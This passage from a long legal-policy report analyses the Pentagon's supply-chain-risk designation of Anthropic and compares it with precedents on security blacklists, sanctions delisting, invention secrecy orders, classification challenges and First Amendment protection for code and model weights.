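The disagreement that matters most for other developers is over when the government must give notice. Lin required it beforehand, while Katsas found it enough that the Pentagon had promptly given notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the D.C. Circuit's ruling as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national-security grounds.

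The process took a fairly long time. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) dates the notice to March 4 but says it did not receive Hegseth's formal determination until March 19, the same day the government filed its opposition to a stay. The Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to Foretek (2026) in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. This was three months after the designation and two weeks after the appeals court hearing. Anthropic had to file a second petition to make sure it could challenge the new decision too.

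A three-month wait may be tolerable for a company that can keep selling to everyone outside the Pentagon, but it would be much more damaging for a developer that had to take its only model offline for all customers. That developer's private interest would weigh more heavily, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not establish that a three-month process would be enough in such a case.

### The case for deference

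The government told Lin that predicting supply-chain risks is part of the Pentagon's special expertise, so courts should be at their "most deferential". A military commander cannot wait for proof that a supplier will cause trouble, because the first proof may be a failure during an operation. Katsas accepted much of this argument and held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

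Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he thinks she underestimated the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare's analysis found serious legal faults in the designation but also accepted that Claude raised real questions about reliability.

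These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for officially finding that the company itself is a security risk, because ordinary procurement law already lets the Pentagon stop buying a product. The government told Lin that ordinary powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That may be a legitimate concern, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin pointed to existing rules on subcontractors that seemed to address it.

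### Where the cases stood in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a three-judge panel. It argued that the September ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported the request.

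In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The rehearing request was still pending on November 20, and no later decision is known.

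In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's final ruling. No public report confirms that it did. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. The California ruling protects the company from the wider measures, including the ban across federal agencies.

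### From an untrusted supplier to a dangerous model

Both statutes limit what the government and its contractors buy, and neither lets an official take a model away from the public. Section 4713 could apply to a technical weakness, because its phrase "any person" includes an outside hacker. Even an agency that fully trusts the developer might therefore exclude a model that outsiders can easily hijack. Neither court considered such a case.

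A developer challenging a capability finding probably couldn't use several of the arguments that helped Anthropic. Suppose officials run a standard test on every new model and restrict one that breaks into 9 of 20 simulated networks. The developer has never criticized the government, and officials wrote down the threshold before they saw the result. The developer would have no obvious retaliation claim and little evidence that the stated reason was false. It also couldn't argue that the government had no articulable basis for its concern, as Lin said of the Pentagon's fear of sabotage.

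Lin's reasoning about mistakes would apply well here, since officials can misunderstand a test as easily as they misunderstood Anthropic's access to Claude. For example, they might give the model passwords that a real attacker would not have. The developer could point this out quickly if it saw the test conditions. But it would be in a weaker position than Anthropic on urgency, because the Pentagon controlled which version of Claude it installed, while a public model that can attack hospitals is available to anyone with an account.

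A requirement to consider less intrusive measures could also help a developer, if the law behind the restriction contained one. Officials would have to explain why filtering the model or limiting it to vetted users was not enough before they shut it down. It might have changed the June export order against Anthropic. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, so limiting access to vetted users was evidently workable for at least one of the models.

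Developers also face conflicting demands about refusals. In June, officials acted against Fable 5 partly because users could get past its safeguards against hacking requests. In September, the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's built-in refusals as part of the reason to exclude it. A developer can reduce this conflict by making separate versions for national-security customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but this does not help if officials distrust the developer itself.

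That distrust left Anthropic without a clear way to get the designation lifted. Katsas attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term, which suggests that accepting the term might have solved the problem. In California, however, the government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as conceding that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. When a restriction rests on a finding about a model's capabilities, engineers can at least change the model and testers can measure it again.

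## Court challenges to security blacklists and blocked investments

Most American law on what the government owes a party it has called a security risk comes from cases unrelated to AI. The early cases concerned an Iranian opposition group, four wind farms in Oregon and an Islamic charity. Since 2021, Chinese companies have relied on those early cases and on ordinary administrative law to challenge a Pentagon blacklist.

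### The Iranian opposition cases

In October 1999, the State Department renewed its designation of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran as a foreign terrorist organization. It added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which had an office in Washington, as another name for the same group. Such a designation lets the government freeze an organization's money in American banks and prosecute people who support it. The department did not warn either group or show them the evidence.

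In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally give notice, share its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it decides. The State Department had argued that national security justified waiting until after the decision. The judges accepted that the government could protect classified information, but they did not see how telling groups that they were about to be designated would damage foreign policy. Garcia later applied the same rule to Hesai.

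The victory changed little at first, because the judges left the designation in force while the State Department went back and followed the required steps. The D.C. Circuit (2003) then rejected the Mojahedin's next challenge.

The Mojahedin later tried what amounts to remediation. In 2008, the group asked the department to revoke the designation, saying that it had given up violence and handed over its weapons. The department refused without letting the group rebut the unclassified material against it, so the D.C. Circuit (2010) sent the decision back. Nearly two years later, the department had still not ruled on the request. In June 2012, the judges gave it four months to decide and warned that they would otherwise cancel the designation themselves. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed the group that September.

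Congress had given the department 180 days to answer such a request, so the judges had a deadline to enforce. The Commerce Department has to decide export appeals only within "a reasonable time", which gives a waiting company no fixed deadline to cite.

### Ralls and the wind farms

The next important case involved a presidential order that Congress had barred courts from reviewing. In March 2012, Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. It notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that checks foreign purchases for security risks, only after closing the deal. On September 28, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies.

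The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) held that the order had taken Ralls's property without due process. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case 12 years later, wrote the opinion. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) called the decision the first appellate ruling that the government must share at least some of its evidence in the committee's reviews.

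Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that the statute's bar on judicial review did not cover Ralls's claim, because Ralls was challenging the process behind the president's decision. This supports the view that a developer can bring a due-process claim against an export order even though the export statute rules out ordinary review.

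The government also argued that Ralls had accepted the risk by buying the companies without first asking for clearance. The judges disagreed because the purchase was valid under Oregon law and asking for clearance was voluntary. A developer that releases a model without the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 could make the same argument if officials later said it had given up its right to a hearing.

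Ralls had met CFIUS officials and given them evidence. According to *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, the judges thought this insufficient because the company could not address concerns that nobody had described to it. After the case went back to the lower court, the government handed over unclassified documents, and the two sides settled in 2015. No court decided whether the wind farms had endangered the Navy site.

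### Al Haramain and secret evidence

Neither ruling gave the challenger any access to classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012) went further. In February 2004, the Treasury froze the funds of an Oregon charity linked to a Saudi organization, and it later designated the charity as a supporter of terrorism. It did not adequately explain its reasons to the charity, even though the money was already frozen and an explanation could hardly have helped anyone move it.

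The judges accepted that the Treasury could rely on classified evidence. But according to the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group for nonprofits, they ruled that the Treasury violated due process by using that evidence without either providing a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. Both measures burden the government fairly little, because a properly written summary contains no secrets and the government has already vetted any lawyer with a clearance.

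The charity stayed on the list anyway. Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* reproduces the court's conclusion that substantial evidence supported two of the Treasury's three reasons. The judges had read the classified record and were confident that better notice would not have changed the result, so they treated the violation as harmless. The government decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling still binds federal trial courts in the western states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

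The D.C. Circuit is more generous to challengers when deciding whether an agency's error was harmless. The Pentagon argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have submitted with notice. Garcia replied that a company that has not seen the case against it cannot be expected to say how it would have answered, and that any uncertainty about the error's effect was enough. But Hesai also stayed listed while the Pentagon reconsidered, so the more generous rule did not bring it a better practical result.

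### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify companies with ties to the Chinese military in 1998. The current list dates from a 2021 law known as section 1260H. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 188 entities by June 2026. Customers often leave listed companies before any legal restriction requires them to.

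| Company | Main public evidence | What the courts did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, phones | A state award to its founder; investment in 5G and AI | Blocked the listing in March 2021 | The Pentagon dropped the listing that May |
| Hesai, laser sensors | A record that the Pentagon expanded during the lawsuit | Upheld the listing in 2025; reversed in August 2026 for lack of notice | On the June 2026 list |
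| DJI, drones | State recognition that brought subsidies | Upheld the listing in 2025; partly reversed in August 2026 | On the June 2026 list |
| WuXi AppTec, drug services | A fund's shareholding; laboratory work | Blocked the listing in August 2026 | Removed in November 2026 |

The Pentagon listed Xiaomi under the older law in January 2021, relying mainly on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the statute's phrase "affiliated with" as requiring something close to control. The evidence fell far short of that, since hundreds of other people had received the award and consumer electronics companies everywhere were investing in 5G and AI. Contreras blocked the listing, and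 two months later he blocked Luokung's in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021).

DJI lost on rather similar evidence. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized the company as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". Many firms shared this honor too, but section 1260H, the newer law, has a different test. It covers companies that knowingly receive government help through science programs connected to China's military planning. The article described cash subsidies and tax breaks for recognized companies, so it was direct evidence of what the statute required, whereas Lei's award was weak evidence of who controlled Xiaomi.

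DJI argued that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it reasonable to infer that the company had received them, since few companies turn down a tax break. DJI's lawyers denied it in their brief, but a lawyer's statement is not evidence. After DJI's loss in 2025, the law firm White & Case had similarly advised companies to prepare their factual record early.

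After Hesai sued over its first listing, the Pentagon withdrew that listing in October 2024 and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds and evidence. A lower court found the new record sufficient in 2025. Garcia did not decide whether that record was sufficient, because Hesai won on the lack of notice. A developer that sues over a weakly reasoned restriction may therefore face a better-supported one a few months later.

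Garcia also wrote the opinion in DJI's case, four days before Hesai's, and rejected DJI's due-process claim. Both companies could have argued that the listing automatically excluded them from government contracts, but only Hesai raised that argument properly. DJI argued instead that the stigma had largely shut it out of its trade. That was hard to believe because expert testimony to a congressional commission credited DJI with 90% of the world's consumer drone market. A developer with strong commercial sales would have the same difficulty making that argument, so it should identify a legal right it has lost.

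### The WuXi AppTec mistake

WuXi's case may be the most useful of the Chinese cases for an AI developer, because the judge found that officials had misunderstood their own evidence. The company had spent almost two years trying to stay off the Pentagon's list. It briefed the Pentagon in August 2024 and answered follow-up questions in writing. It met officials again in November 2025, unaware that the deputy secretary had told Congress a month earlier that it belonged on the list. On June 8, 2026, it wrote to him again to dispute the allegations, and the Pentagon posted the new list hours later. The public justification was one sentence long, and WuXi first saw parts of the 23-page report behind it during the lawsuit.

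In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed that report claim by claim. The Pentagon said that a Chinese state company owned 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. According to the Pentagon's sources, however, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that the fund held about $200,000 of WuXi stock, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

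The other two grounds concerned medical studies at Chinese hospitals, one of them a military hospital. The Pentagon said that WuXi had won approval for the studies and conducted them in partnership with the military hospital and with universities supervised by the state agency that oversees defense science and technology. The Pentagon relied on a table that listed drug companies as the applicants and WuXi only as a third-party laboratory. The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at one of these hospitals. Chief Judge James Boasberg observed that, under the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would be a Chinese military company.

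Boasberg only compared the report with its sources, so he did not need to second-guess any prediction about national security. He also declined to consider whether WuXi's actual role might be enough to justify the listing, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave.

WuXi still had to show that it could not wait for a final judgment. Courts usually treat lost money as repairable, but the federal government's legal immunity would have prevented WuXi from recovering damages. The Pentagon argued that the losses were small compared with WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg rejected that comparison because customers were leaving every week and moving a drug program back from a competitor would be slow and expensive. This reasoning is more favorable to companies than the D.C. Circuit's refusal to grant Anthropic a stay in April, although WuXi's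 case did not involve the military's AI supply during a conflict.

The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list on November 10 to comply with the order, Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026) reported. The removal is "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice as reported by Bureaucracy Times. Boasberg had also left the department free to try again with an accurate account of the evidence.

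### How judges use evidence the challenger never sees

Section 1260H and several other security laws let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. The judge decides whether it supports the government's decision, and the challenger's lawyers may not know what the evidence concerns.

In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defense industry, leaving only the heading. The lower court never read the full version and instead built a justification from other parts of the report and the arguments of government lawyers. The D.C. Circuit held that this was wrong, because the blacked-out reasons might have had nothing to do with those arguments. It sent the question back for the lower court to read the blacked-out explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some form of access.

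It is unclear how far the government can rely on classified evidence. In the Mojahedin's case, the D.C. Circuit noted in 2010 that it had never had to decide whether a terrorist designation could stand if the classified evidence was essential to it. The unclassified record had been enough in each earlier case.

The government has good reasons to keep some evidence from a company. Disclosure could endanger informants, and a foreign company's executives may answer to the government that the United States is spying on. Private review by a judge lets someone outside the agency examine the material, but the judge has to find any mistakes without the company's help. WuXi knew who owned its shares and what its laboratories did, and it could explain both to Boasberg. If the Pentagon had classified the report, a judge might not have noticed the difference between 5.32% of a fund and 5.32% of a company.

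A lawyer with a security clearance can argue against secret evidence but usually cannot discuss it with the client. Britain's special advocates work under a similar restriction. This could seriously handicap an AI developer, because a lawyer reading a test log would need an engineer to explain whether the testers had set up the model correctly. For the challenge to be effective, the court would also have to let a cleared engineer see the evidence.

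### Treasury delisting as a model for remediation

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, has an unusually explicit rule on removal from its lists. Under 31 CFR 501.807, a listed party may argue that the original decision lacked a sufficient basis or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. It may appeal and offer remedies in the same request. The rule's examples of remedies include reorganizing a company and having particular people resign. OFAC can ask for more information and must give a written decision.

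A company can get off a sanctions list by changing its ownership and governance, as the Russian aluminum producer Rusal and its parent company, En+, did. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned both in April 2018 because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled them. Deripaska then cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to below 45%, and the companies accepted new independent directors, outside audits and regular reports to OFAC. OFAC described the terms in a public letter to Congress that December and lifted the sanctions on the companies in January 2019. Deripaska remained under sanctions.

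These terms addressed the reason for the sanctions, Deripaska's control, and outsiders could judge whether they went far enough. Many members of Congress thought they did not, and a resolution to block the deal passed the House but failed in the Senate. Outsiders could not judge Anthropic's June fix in the same way, because officials never published a standard for it.

A similar rule for AI models would let a developer propose a new filter, a list of vetted customers or an outside monitor, and would require officials to reply in writing. It should also correct the main weakness of the Treasury rule, which sets no deadline for a decision and lets OFAC refuse to meet the applicant. Congress did better in the BIOSECURE Act, a law on biotechnology suppliers. Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026) explains that under the Act, a listed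 company can submit evidence that it no longer meets the definition, and the White House budget office must respond within a fixed period.

Remediation works only if the listed party controls the source of the problem. In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Nobody could alter or switch off its core programs. A federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that those programs were not property that OFAC could block, and OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025. Similarly, a developer that has published a model's weights can improve the next version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

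### Foreign developers

The D.C. Circuit held in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (1999) that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights there. In 2001, the Iranian groups showed a sufficient connection to the country by pointing to an office in Washington and a possible interest in an American bank account. Two Irish republican groups failed to show one in *32 County Sovereignty Committee v. Department of State* (2002), although American supporters had rented post office boxes and used a bank account to send the groups money.

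WuXi would have had little trouble passing this test, because it has six facilities and about 450 employees in the United States. A laboratory in China whose only American connection is downloads of its model would probably fail, as the Irish groups did. An American office or a subsidiary with its own assets would help. Renting American servers might also help, but that is a guess.

A foreign developer without constitutional rights may still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Xiaomi won its injunction under that Act. The Act would not help against an export restriction, however, so the developer would have to claim that the agency exceeded its legal authority (an ultra vires claim), as Esquel did when it lost.

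Americans can sometimes bring the case instead. Three Xiaomi shareholders joined its lawsuit, and an American subsidiary or customer could sue over its own losses. Free-speech claims may also depend on American plaintiffs. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. However, it had recognized Americans' right to receive political mail from overseas in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Courts have not settled whether that right extends to downloading a foreign AI model.

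A listed company can also challenge individual consequences of its listing. The Pentagon added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, to its list in June 2026. On October 26, a federal judge in California blocked a rule that barred firms that lobby for Alibaba from Pentagon business, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The injunction did not remove Alibaba from the list.

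### Applying these cases to a capability finding

Officials can misstate their sources in a report on a model, as they did in the report on WuXi. For example, they might report that the model worked unaided when the test log records that a tester gave it a password. A judge could reject that finding without deciding how dangerous the model is, provided that the judge or the developer had seen the log.

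A developer would have a much harder time arguing that the NSA had chosen the wrong test or set the threshold too low, because judges defer to agencies on technical predictions as well as on national security.

A developer would also want to argue that competing models were just as capable, as Anthropic did in June. DJI made a similar argument when it said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had received the same Chinese recognition. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. The argument would be stronger if the NSA had already tested a competitor's model, found the same abilities and not restricted it, because agencies normally have to explain why they treat similar cases differently.

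Testers can check a finding about a model's capabilities by repeating the test, and the result may change. Most blacklistings rest on facts that can't be retested, such as a company's history with the Chinese military. Suppose the threshold for a capability finding is 9 successes in 20 independent attempts. A model that succeeds 35% of the time on average would still reach the threshold in about 24% of such tests. A right to a second test could therefore help a developer more than a right to cross-examine officials about the first.

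The secrecy problem may also be easier to solve in a capability case than in a terrorism case, where the secret is often who supplied the information. The evidence in a capability case concerns the developer's own product, and without revealing the test questions, officials could probably disclose which version they ran, what tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. They would have a stronger reason to withhold details if the model had found a flaw in a real network that its owner had not yet repaired.

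The cases are a poor guide to whether restrictions on an AI model should stay in force during a dispute. Hesai and DJI could keep selling to most of their customers during further proceedings, unlike a developer that had to withdraw its model. But mistakenly restoring a model could do immediate harm, whereas letting WuXi compete for contracts did not oblige anyone to hire it. Courts may also act too slowly, since Xiaomi waited about six weeks for its injunction and WuXi about eight, both longer than the export order against Anthropic lasted.

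## Secrecy orders on inventions and limits on publishing code

Unlike the Pentagon's blacklist, which names companies, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181–188) lets officials restrict a particular technology, even one that a private inventor developed without government money. The inventor can appeal a secrecy order, which expires after a year unless officials renew it, and the government may owe compensation. By contrast, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models applied "until further notice" and gave the company no right to payment.

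### How a secrecy order works

The Act applies to patent applications because a patent tells the public how to make and use an invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents looks for applications whose publication might harm national security and shows them to the Pentagon and other defense agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The applicant gets notice of the order but no chance to respond first.

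Applicants can't easily tell which inventions are at risk of a secrecy order, because the list officials use to screen them is classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that included inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical warfare agents.

A secrecy order covers the invention as well as the application, so the inventor can't describe it at a conference or show it to a customer. Willful disclosure can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine under the U.S. Code. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

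An inventor who objects must first petition the Commissioner to rescind the order. If the Commissioner refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and gets a hearing. *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual, gives no deadline for the decision. The appeal is somewhat more independent than an export appeal to the head of BIS, because a defense agency, rather than the Secretary, usually requested the secrecy. But the Act does not specify whether the Secretary can overrule that agency. Nestor thinks petitions are unlikely to succeed, since inventors may not know why officials chose their applications.

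Remediation may work better. The manual lets an applicant delete the sensitive material if the rest still explains how to make and use the invention. It tells applicants to ask the sponsoring agency which parts are sensitive and whether deleting them would be enough. An AI developer would benefit from a similar answer before its engineers start work on a filter. According to a US official, Anthropic's first changes in June failed the government's tests.

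Officials can also choose how strict an order is. One type lets the inventor apply for patents in 18 allied countries. A second lets companies with a Pentagon security agreement share the invention under the rules for classified information. The strictest type forbids disclosure to anyone without written consent, although inventors can ask for a permit to tell particular people. A similarly graded order on Fable 5 could have kept it available in allied countries.

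To renew an order, the agency must determine each year that the national interest still requires it. The Act suspends this requirement during wars and declared national emergencies. President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept orders in force without annual renewal until the late 1970s.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. *Your patent sucks*, a video talk on patent law, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover inventions made by or for the government. Officials imposed about 15 a year on average on private inventors from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and 18 in fiscal 2025.

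Secrecy orders come up for renewal every year but rarely end. Officials rescinded 40 in fiscal 2024, fewer than 1% of those in force. This suggests that an expiry date gives a developer little protection if the agency that wanted the restriction can renew it alone. It does not show that agencies renew orders carelessly, because many cover military technology that may still need protection.

### How compensation claims have fared

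An inventor can ask the sponsoring agency for compensation once the patent office finds that only the secrecy order is preventing a patent. The agency may settle the claim in full. If the two sides can't agree, it may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, if the agency values the loss at $400,000 and the inventor values it at $1 million, the agency can pay at most $300,000 without a settlement. Alternatively, the inventor can wait for the patent and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

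Few private inventors have been compensated for secrecy orders. A 1980 House committee report, quoted by Nestor, called their right to compensation "more illusory than real". Maune (2012), in *Patent Secrecy Orders*, attributes this largely to courts requiring proof of actual losses. An inventor who may not describe a product to customers can hardly show how many would have bought it. Agencies can also delay their answer and then argue that the inventor sued too early.

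James Constant's radar invention was under a secrecy order from 1969 to 1971. In 1980, Judge Davis of the Court of Claims read the Act as setting few conditions for a suit by someone who already holds a patent, but the courts denied Constant damages in 1982.

Alton Hornback waited longer for the government to lift its secrecy order. The patent office imposed the order in 1987, a year after he applied for a patent on a sensor, and it stayed in place until 1999. Finnegan's *Invention Secrecy Act Provides No Relief to Patent Owners for Government Use* (2010) explains that earlier litigation barred his claim for the period before he received the patent. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, then held that the Act does not cover government use after a patent is granted. Patent owners must sue over that use under a different law.

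Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic had more success challenging secrecy orders on their invention, a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Their *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014) contested orders from January 2009 and November 2013. The government settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes this as a rare payment to private inventors.

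A developer whose model was already on sale could prove its losses more easily, because it could show what customers were paying just before the shutdown. A developer with an unreleased model would have the same trouble proving losses as the inventors.

### Why secrecy law rarely covers a private model

A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent and keeping its methods as trade secrets. Maune warns that poor compensation encourages inventors to do this. If a developer did apply for a patent on a training method and received a secrecy order, the order would forbid it to disclose the method. It could probably still sell access to a model trained that way, provided users could not work out the method from the model's answers.

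Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including information that others produce for it. Officials can therefore classify the NSA's test questions and its report on a model. They can't make a privately trained model secret just by marking it "Top Secret", and regulating the developer doesn't give them control of the model in the order's sense. The order could cover a model that a company trained for the Pentagon or on classified data.

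The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule goes further because it applies to private work. The information it makes secret, called Restricted Data, includes the production of nuclear material as well as weapons design. The U.S. Code's *Patent application disclosures* provides for payment when the government gives another country Restricted Data based on a patent application that the U.S. government does not own, so Congress evidently expected Restricted Data to include private work. A workable nuclear bomb design written by a chatbot could also be Restricted Data. No similar law covers hacking techniques. Mark and Scher regard the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, which would require new legislation.

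Courts have rarely considered whether the Constitution allows such a rule. In March 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case that September after others published similar information, and no appeals court decided whether the restriction was lawful.

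### Challenging a secrecy marking

A developer may want to contest the secrecy of the government's evidence even if officials can't classify its model. Executive Order 13526 lets an "authorized holder", meaning someone entitled to see the information, challenge its classification. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classification Challenges* confirms that holders outside the classifying agency may do so. If a developer's engineer had a security clearance and had received the NSA's findings, the engineer should therefore qualify, but a developer that had never seen the findings would not.

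The challenger need only ask in writing why the information is classified. The agency must offer review by an impartial official or panel and protect good-faith challengers from retaliation. That protection could matter to a developer that depends on the same agency to clear its next model. However, it covers only the challenge to the marking and would be hard to enforce if officials became less cooperative.

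The agency has 60 days to answer or say when it will. If it refuses, the challenger can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has members from several departments. The challenger can go straight to the panel if the agency has not answered after 120 days. The National Archives' *Classification Challenges* sets out the remaining steps. The challenger generally has 60 days from the agency's final decision to appeal to the panel, which can overturn the marking by majority vote. The agency then has 60 days to ask the president to reverse the panel's decision.

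The information stays classified throughout, and the panel can't review Restricted Data. Agencies don't have to process a challenge to information that is the subject of pending litigation, so a developer that sues first may lose access to this procedure, at least until the suit ends.

In 2016, 17.5% of challenges succeeded, according to a 2021 article by the Federation of American Scientists. Almost all of the Pentagon's 633 challenges that fiscal year came from two organizations, Pacific Command and the Missile Defense Agency. The Pentagon's large intelligence agencies, including the NSA, recorded no more than three challenges in fiscal 2017. The success rate therefore gives little idea of how the NSA would treat an AI developer.

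The appeals panel decided only four appeals between September 2020 and March 2021, when more than 1,000 were pending. The pandemic had curtailed its work, but the article also cited longstanding administrative problems.

Winning a challenge would let the developer show the evidence to engineers without security clearances, who might find the mistake that led to the restriction on the model, but it would not remove the restriction.

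### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

A developer might also argue that a restriction violates the First Amendment by stopping speech before it happens (a "prior restraint"). Anthropic's retaliation claim instead concerned punishment for what the company had already said.

The main case on licensing speech involved a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship law lacked three safeguards:

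- The censor must go to court to stop a film and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

Maryland's law required the exhibitor to bring the case, and a film could stay off the screen for months while he did so. A developer that has to sue to get its model back online is in much the same position.

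In the 1990s, programmers relied on *Freedman* to challenge the government's export controls on encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code (the version of a program that people write and read) for his encryption program, Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The rules' faults included requiring Commerce to decide internal appeals only within "a reasonable time" and barring courts from reviewing refusals. Both features remain in the export rules.

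The decision is not binding, however, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing. The panel had also protected only source code, not object code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit reasoned similarly and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

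### Releasing weights and offering access

These cases give the strongest protection to a research paper about a model. According to Mark and Scher, classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think the First Amendment probably also protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them much as Bernstein's colleagues discussed Snuffle.

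Mark and Scher expect courts to treat weights differently. Nobody can read a trillion numbers for their ideas, and the numbers serve mainly to run a machine, as object code does. A developer could reply that researchers study and modify published weights and report what they find, so releasing them is part of a scientific exchange. That argument is stronger for a university publishing a small model with a paper than for a company releasing a commercial product. Even if a judge accepted it, the government could still argue under *Junger* that anyone who downloads the weights can use the model to attack a network.

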